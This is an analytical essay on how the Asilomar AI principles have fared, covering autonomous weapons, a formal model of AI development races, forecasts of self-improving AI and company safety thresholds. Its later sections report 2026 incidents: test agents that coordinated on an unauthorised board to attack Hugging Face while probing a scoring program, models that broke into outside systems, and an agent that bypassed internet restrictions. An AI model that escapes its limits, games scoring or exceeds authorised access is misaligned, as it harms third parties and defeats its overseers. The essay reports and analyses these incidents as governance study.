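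The Montréal Declaration reserves the decision to kill for human beings and forbids people to transfer responsibility for it to an AI system. An army could still use AI to find targets and aim, as long as a person decided whether to fire. IEEE's committee had noticed that, under such rules, a school bus could stop beside the target during the several minutes an operator might take to approve a weapon's request to fire. It is also unclear whether permission to attack a target lasts indefinitely. The declaration does not specify how recent or specific the human decision must be.

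Google's 2018 pledge covered only its own work. After employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, the company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. It said it would continue other work for armed forces. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a company blog post at the time, Demis Hassabis and senior executive James Manyika described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

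In a February 2026 statement on an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write the limits into law. That September, the institute and six governments co-sponsored a forum in New York, where ministers and United Nations officials called on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November. If the main military powers joined it, a treaty could give states the shared obligations that Weld found missing in principle 18.

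A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect most competition over AI. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* supports principle 18 but describes AI as an essential tool for economic and political competition as well as war.

### Principle 5

The Future of Life Institute listed its principle on development races under "Research Issues", not among the long-term issues. It reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It therefore applies to a team building a medical chatbot as well as to one building AGI. The word "actively" means that being careful is not enough.

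The principle relies on existing safety standards, but in 2017 developers had no common standard for advanced AI. It also includes no guidance for a careful team whose rivals refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it is one answer, though only for the last stage of a race.

*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) explained that the first team to make a breakthrough gains money, prestige and market power, so every team has reason to hurry. That does not by itself show that teams would accept a serious risk of disaster, since a disaster would hurt them too.

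### A model of a development race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to show how teams that fear a disaster could still make one likely. They called the competition an "arms race", although the model contains no weapons. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
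- μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is low, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by neglecting safety. If μ is high, neglect gains it little.
- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

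If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both take complete precautions, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then cuts its precautions, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Since it values winning at 1 and losing at 0, that gain is worth about 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster if the team wins. It would have won half the time anyway, so the expected loss is only 0.005, and the team comes out ahead by making the cut.

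The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting precautions. As precautions fall, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. At s = 0.5, the gain from another small cut equals the loss from the added risk of disaster. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own precautions, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. In general, when no team knows any capabilities, s = μ/(en), or 1 if that figure is above 1.

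The cuts have raised the chance of disaster to 50 per cent. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

Both teams would avoid this loss if they followed principle 5 and kept complete precautions, but each would be tempted to cheat. If one team secretly reduced s to about 0.82 while the other kept complete precautions, the cheating team would win two times out of three. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.54, and the honest team's would fall to 0.33. Both teams can therefore prefer an agreement and still break it if nobody checks.

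The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster for this case and three variations:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

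More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, each would win only one time in five without cutting precautions, so it has less to lose by taking extra risk. But more teams can make the race safer when skill matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

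Less enmity always reduces the danger. If the two teams mind losing only half as much and know nothing about capabilities, they take complete precautions.

Information has the least intuitive effect. The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because no team learns that it is in a close race or has fallen behind. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks. When every team knows every capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At e = 1, its precautions equal its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance.

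Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between groups, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They also favoured technical approaches in which carelessness saves little time. They acknowledged that keeping capabilities secret could make trust harder to build.

### The assumptions behind the result

The model shows that careful people can end up in a dangerous race under certain conditions, some of which are open to dispute. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity between laboratories or the value of μ.

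In the model, the race ends when one team builds the first AI. If a second team could catch up within months and share the market, losing would matter less, which would have the same effect as lower enmity. The danger is therefore greatest if the first very capable system gives its developer a lasting advantage, for example by improving itself faster than rivals can catch up.

In the model, precautions also always slow a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so a company would do it without any agreement. The model applies to the remaining work, such as months of testing for a danger that customers never see.

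Another assumption is that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, which may make the race look safer than it is. IEEE's committee on advanced AI warned that researchers tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and a team that underestimated the danger would skip more precautions. The model also assumes that complete precautions reduce the risk to zero. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, a promise not to cut corners is not enough, and teams would have to agree not to build it.

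The most important condition for principle 5 is that the teams choose alone, with no inspector, no penalties and no later round in which to punish cheating. Enough inspection and a large enough penalty would remove the gain of 0.04 from cheating.

Researchers took up this problem soon after Asilomar. In May 2017 GoodAI (2017), a company in Prague, hosted a workshop on how an AI race might develop and how to avoid it, and planned a worldwide challenge on the subject. From 2018 to 2021, the Future of Life Institute funded a project on incentives for complying with safety agreements, which the principle itself does not cover. One result was the conference paper *Modelling and influencing the AI bidding war* (2019).

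### Can talk of a race cause one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race, like an actual race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. A government that expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage may relax its rules and distrust offers of cooperation. The rival may then do the same, even if neither was racing before.

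The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. The warnings helped justify a large American build-up, and a Soviet one followed.

The race model also gives some support to this objection, though Armstrong and colleagues did not discuss rhetoric. If talk of a race makes two teams more hostile, it raises e. In the two-team case without information, increasing e from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent, even though neither team has become more capable.

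Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* applies the objection to the United States and China. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has not concentrated computing power as a national AGI project would require. The developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. However, China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes exploring ways to develop general AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI.

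Transformer also describes how American companies used the idea. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned against a competitive race. In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the US AI Action Plan. The finished plan opens with a declaration of a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, one Chinese participant said the plan made it hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

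False claims about a race can do harm because others may act on them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar view from a collection of essays published at Cambridge University.

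The best reply to this objection is that some of the competition is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric reflected changes in strategy, as companies competed for a small number of researchers and China announced its ambition to lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's later view that the existing AGI race is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". The objection is therefore much stronger against talk of a national race than against principle 5, which concerns developers and names no enemy. Companies had commercial reasons to hurry before anyone warned them about a race, and they could hardly agree on precautions without discussing why they were tempted to cut them.

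It is uncertain how much harm the rhetoric has done. American spending and export controls followed warnings about China, but they also followed real Chinese progress. Several of the works that make the case for harm rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they are not independent confirmations. Transformer's article, for example, draws on a study he co-wrote.

### How developers have acted

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

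This is close to what the race model predicts when everyone knows who is ahead, because the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. The change is defensible, because a careless developer may win if only the most careful one stops. But if every developer adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest. Developers could avoid this by stopping together, the kind of cooperation principle 5 calls for.

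A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops advanced models, wrote that "Dario is right".

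ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic about an industry-wide slowdown, implying that it was unnecessary and citing Meta's own delay of a model. His position is that each company can decide for itself when to wait. That may work when a danger threatens the company's own customers or reputation, but in the race model, a company that waits alone loses.

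On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Auditors could help the companies trust each other's precautions, but the accord does not appear to limit how fast anyone develops AI. The companies also do not seem to have announced any joint limit of their own by early October.

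Amodei's record also shows that someone can favour cooperation at one level and competition at another. According to Transformer, in 2024 he supported an "entente" in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips. If American companies slowed down together, they would soon have to decide whether to make the slowdown depend on what Chinese developers did.

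### What would show that cooperation is real

A public endorsement is weak evidence of cooperation, because it requires little of a company, which can gain from appearing responsible. A pause after an accident is only slightly better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 after their systems caused incidents, but a company might do that to protect itself even if it had no rivals. Evidence of cooperation would have to show a company making a sacrifice that it would not make unless its rivals did too.

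A written standard would make it easier to judge whether a developer had been careful enough. Developers could agree, for example, that a system scoring above a certain threshold on a hacking test must not go into wider use until an outside team has tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. Each company would have to publish the result and its decision. If one released a system whose safeguards the team had defeated, the others could point to a specific breach.

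Reports from embedded evaluators would be good evidence of compliance if the evaluators could observe training as well as finished products, and could report a violation without the company's permission. The reports should concentrate on precautions, because an agreement depends on information about safety, and information about capability is dangerous in the race model. An evaluator could confirm that a company had completed the required tests without telling rivals how far ahead it was, although some test results would reveal capability as well as safety.

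Penalties matter too, because the team that cheats in the two-team example gains only if it keeps its prize. Companies could not easily create penalties alone, and an agreement between competitors to delay products might violate competition law. If a government authorised such an agreement and could fine companies that broke it, that would be stronger evidence than another joint statement. For races between countries, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) proposes safety standards, verification and controls on computing power. Each government would be giving up a possible advantage, so inspectors would have to be able to detect a large secret project before it succeeded.

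A close race would be the hardest test of principle 5. A company that is a year ahead can wait without much risk of being overtaken, and one that is a year behind may welcome a slowdown for selfish reasons. If two companies expected to finish within weeks of each other and both delayed because neither had met a shared standard, that would be strong evidence that they were following something like it.

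## How the provisions on capability and self-improvement have fared

When the Asilomar participants and IEEE's committee wrote about self-improving AI, no such system existed, and many researchers thought it was too early to work on the problem. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic claimed that AI systems were doing a substantial part of their AI research. It is now possible to check whether the provisions came too early and to look for signs that developers have acted on them.

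### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey that 352 machine-learning researchers answered in May and June 2016, about seven months before the Asilomar conference. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the survey.

The researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave this a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by about 2061. Some of them were asked a nearly equivalent question, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their average answer was 122 years. They expected the job of AI researcher to last another 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. These answers can't all be right, because machines that did every task better than people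 by 2061 would also do AI research better.

Half the respondents thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong, and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every task within two years of first surpassing them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had found that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level machines, which could leave much more time for testing than two years would.

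Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 per cent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Most respondents therefore agreed with the Asilomar participants that the subject was important but disagreed that it was urgent.

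### How the forecasts have moved

AI Impacts, a research group where Grace worked, helped run the 2016 survey and has repeated it three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the 2023 round, with 2,778 researchers. The fourth round, with 1,580 researchers, took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported them. The table shows when respondents expected the chance of each development to reach 50 per cent.

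| Survey year | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The largest change in the first column came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. According to Portfolio, the median estimated probability of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, also rose, from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024.

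These surveys have serious weaknesses. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are unusually optimistic about AI's potential. AI Impacts pointed to a possible bias in the other direction, since researchers at the leading companies now publish less and so were probably under-represented. The surveys also predate the strongest evidence of AI systems doing AI research.

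The gap between the two columns was still 56 years in 2024, although the questions are almost the same. Asilomar principle 19 is based on the lack of consensus about AI's future capabilities, and there is still no consensus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that experts disagreed about the extent and timing of advances expected by 2028–2030.

### Results that tested assumed limits

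Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, around 2050. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student. The company ran this test itself, and the model did not work under examination conditions, but even a much lower score would have come decades earlier than expected.

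Respondents also thought it would take about 43 years for AI to routinely find and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that many came with proofs a computer can check, while OpenAI said the others could contain errors. Mathematicians have not had time to judge how many are good enough for a top journal, so it is too early to say that AI has reached this milestone.

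In March 2026 the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent the same day with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's working context. The model was the same in both tests, so the lower score was not its limit.

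In January 2017, IBM forecast that AI would not realistically attain "independent agency". That now looks hard to defend if the phrase means acting for long periods without instructions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the figure was 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

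Experts also expected some advances too early. The respondents of 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in under six years, but no robot could do so by 2022. The record is therefore a stronger reason to doubt confident forecasts than to believe any particular date. Principle 19 makes no forecast, so fast progress cannot prove it right. But the results do show that a government or company would have planned badly if it had relied on the limits that many specialists expected in mathematics.

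Sudden jumps in ability also support one of the review triggers that IEEE's committee proposed, which applies when a system dramatically outperforms expectations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree on how unpredictable these jumps are.

### AI systems in AI research

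Anthropic has published the most direct measurement of AI's part in AI research. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models rated how much of each piece of work Claude had led, so the estimate depends on the judgement of systems closely related to the one being assessed. The increase may be more reliable than either percentage if the models made similar errors in both months.

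A share of 26 per cent does not imply a similar increase in speed. If the index measured working time, Claude did its share instantly, and people did everything else at their old pace, a project that used to take 100 days would take 74, which is about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace in this way. The real gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, if AI also speeds up the work that people lead.

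OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was OpenAI's own assessment, and it said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

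*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested more open-ended work by giving AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that agents can run experiments before they can reliably judge what the experiments show.

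If AI systems were already making AI research much faster, overall progress should have sped up in 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. But that acceleration began nearly two years before February 2026, when Claude still led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research. Since then the index has kept rising at about the same rate, roughly 14 to 16 points a year. The rate has not visibly doubled again so far, although the models that Claude helped to develop over the summer may not have come out yet.

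The evidence therefore shows that AI systems help develop their successors, but not that the gains compound, as they would in recursive self-improvement. Researchers disagree about how close recursive self-improvement is. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see unpublished systems but also have a stake in their success.

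Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 26 per cent thought recursive self-improvement already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years. Only 3 per cent said it would never happen. The poll is small and may not be representative, but it suggests that researchers now argue mainly about when self-improving systems will arrive and what counts as one.

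Within ten years of Principle 22 and the IEEE triggers, developers were measuring the share of their research that AI systems led. The provisions were therefore not too early, in the sense of addressing something too remote to matter.

### Where people still expect limits

Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, still expects large language models, today's main approach, to fall short of human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path" to it. His view is consistent with Principle 19, which is about AI in general, unless he also claims that every other method will fail. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but only 4 per cent thought nobody could build it.

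*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts and skilled forecasters, reported slower expectations. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected AGI in 2050 if it does arrive by then. The institute's standard for AGI is demanding, because AI must outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

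A forecast of 2050 is compatible with capability caution if the forecaster also takes earlier dates seriously. Progress in mathematics and programming does not prove that AI has no limits, because computers can often check answers in those fields, which makes training easier. The same methods may work less well where success is slow or difficult to measure.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

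Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written rules that resemble principle 22 and the IEEE triggers. Each has tried to identify how capable its models would have to be at AI research before it needed stronger protections.

- Anthropic's policy of October 2024 applied when a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or could make AI progress about twice as fast as its average for 2018–2024. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. It rewrote the policy in February 2026.
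- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.
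- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 version, has one level for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for a model that can replace any Google team working on AI, at a similar cost.

These thresholds depend on what a model can do or has done, so they cover unintended self-improvement, as the IEEE triggers do. They are more exact than IEEE's "rapidly improves itself", because a company can check whether a new generation took a fifth of the usual time to develop. But by then the acceleration would have continued for months, so this threshold, like IEEE's, could come too late.

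The thresholds still leave much to judgement. OpenAI's "research intern" sounds close to the mid-career engineer assistant in its definition of "High", but a company could argue that an intern who often needs help does not meet that standard. As of early October 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that a model had crossed a threshold for AI research.

The companies also decide for themselves, and it remains unclear whether reviewers could stop a project, a question IEEE's committee left unanswered. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of widespread internal use of a model before allowing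 it. That recommendation bears directly on AI research, where a model can have its greatest effect before any customer uses it. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also often worried that progress might accelerate out of public view.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work on advanced models in 2026. Most of the pauses followed security incidents, and none happened because a model had reached a self-improvement threshold.

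The most serious incident was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The attack showed why IEEE's committee had asked for secure test environments.

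OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model improves by trial and error in response to a score. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

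On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company stopped that run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

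Read strictly, the three IEEE triggers would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. METR described agents that escaped their limits, which is different from resisting shutdown, and the attack did not involve self-improvement. The committee offered the triggers only as examples, but the case shows that a short list of warning signs can easily omit the first one to appear.

One decision in August resembled the committee's idea of agreeing on triggers in advance. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. The written threshold had apparently changed what staff were allowed to do, but it was a threshold for hacking, and OpenAI had written it itself. OpenAI also decides when its September pause will end, since it promised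 to resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

### Looking for influence

A company rule of 2025 may resemble a principle of 2017 without being derived from it, since two groups worried about self-improving AI might well reach similar conclusions separately. If the company's drafters cited the principle, that would at least show they had considered it.

The companies' frameworks published up to 2025 do not appear to mention the Asilomar principles or the IEEE chapter. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and developed its first policy with advice from the organisation that became METR.

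IEEE's committee took its examples of failure from a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Any resemblance between Anthropic's rules and the committee's advice may therefore come partly from Amodei's earlier work.

Legislators have cited the Asilomar principles more openly. California's legislature endorsed all 23 in a non-binding resolution in 2018. The state's binding 2025 law on advanced AI, which makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, drew on a new expert report that the governor had requested. The OpenAI Charter has had a clearer effect, because two attorneys general made its adoption a condition of accepting the company's restructuring.

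Influence can also pass between people without a citation. Demis Hassabis signed the Asilomar principles and leads one of the three companies that later wrote thresholds for AI research. He may have remembered principle 22 when his company wrote its thresholds, or he may have signed because he already agreed with it. Minutes or early drafts might show which, but companies rarely publish them.

### Whether a code changes decisions

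Hagendorff asked whether ethical guidelines affect decisions in AI and answered, "No, most often not." He relied heavily on an experiment reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The code covers computing in general and comes from the Association for Computing Machinery, whose US policy council wrote the USACM principles.

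The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations involving matters such as collecting users' data, copying code and reporting a problem. For each, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

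The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for either students or professionals. The result was the same when McNamara and colleagues counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

This is good evidence that a brief look at a general code does not greatly change people's answers. It is weaker evidence for Hagendorff's claim that the effectiveness of codes is almost zero. The control group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. In some situations there was little room for improvement. For example, 32 of the 34 students without the code chose to stay at the office instead of copying the company's data to a personal drive.

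The groups were also too small to detect modest effects. In the situation about reporting a problem, 71 per cent of professionals with the code chose the first action, compared with 59 per cent of those without it. In groups of about 50, that difference could easily be chance, but a real difference of that size could matter in a large company. McNamara and colleagues also cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two with no significant effect.

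Students who mentioned a real scandal differed more clearly from the rest. One situation resembled the Volkswagen case, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pass emissions tests they would otherwise have failed. None of the 19 students who mentioned that scandal was willing to write such software, while some of the others were. The scandal may not explain the difference, because students who follow the news may already have cared more about ethics. Still, the result fits the events of 2026, when developers stopped training after actual break-ins.

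The experiment is weaker evidence about the Asilomar and IEEE provisions. Developers answered its questionnaire alone, whereas a decision to halt a training run involves managers, investors and rivals. A code that does not change an engineer's private judgement might still help that engineer to object, because colleagues can see that the company made a promise. It might equally have no effect once a large sum of money is at stake. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility with provisions on self-improving AI.

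### How the companies score on existential safety

The Future of Life Institute now grades AI companies, which allows some comparison of their conduct with the concerns of 2017. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, none of which simply measures compliance with an Asilomar principle. Seven experts assigned the grades using evidence available up to 3 June.

Existential safety was the weakest of the six areas. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The Independent reported that no company had scored above a D in the previous edition. The reviewers credited some attempts to address the danger, including Meta's provisions on loss of control, but judged them entirely inadequate. They doubted, for example, that methods for understanding a model's reasoning would be enough, because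 detecting a dangerous plan does not prevent it.

The index is not an independent test of the Asilomar principles, because the Future of Life Institute convened the conference and still describes itself as best known for developing them. The seven reviewers included Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, and Stuart Russell. People who have long argued that companies should prepare for extreme risks are likely to grade strictly, though their expertise also helps them recognise a weak safety plan. The grades also partly reflect how much companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had to judge them from public material.

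The finding on pauses depends less on the reviewers' standards, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous level, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Less than three months after the index stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training anyway, because their models had broken into other organisations' computers.
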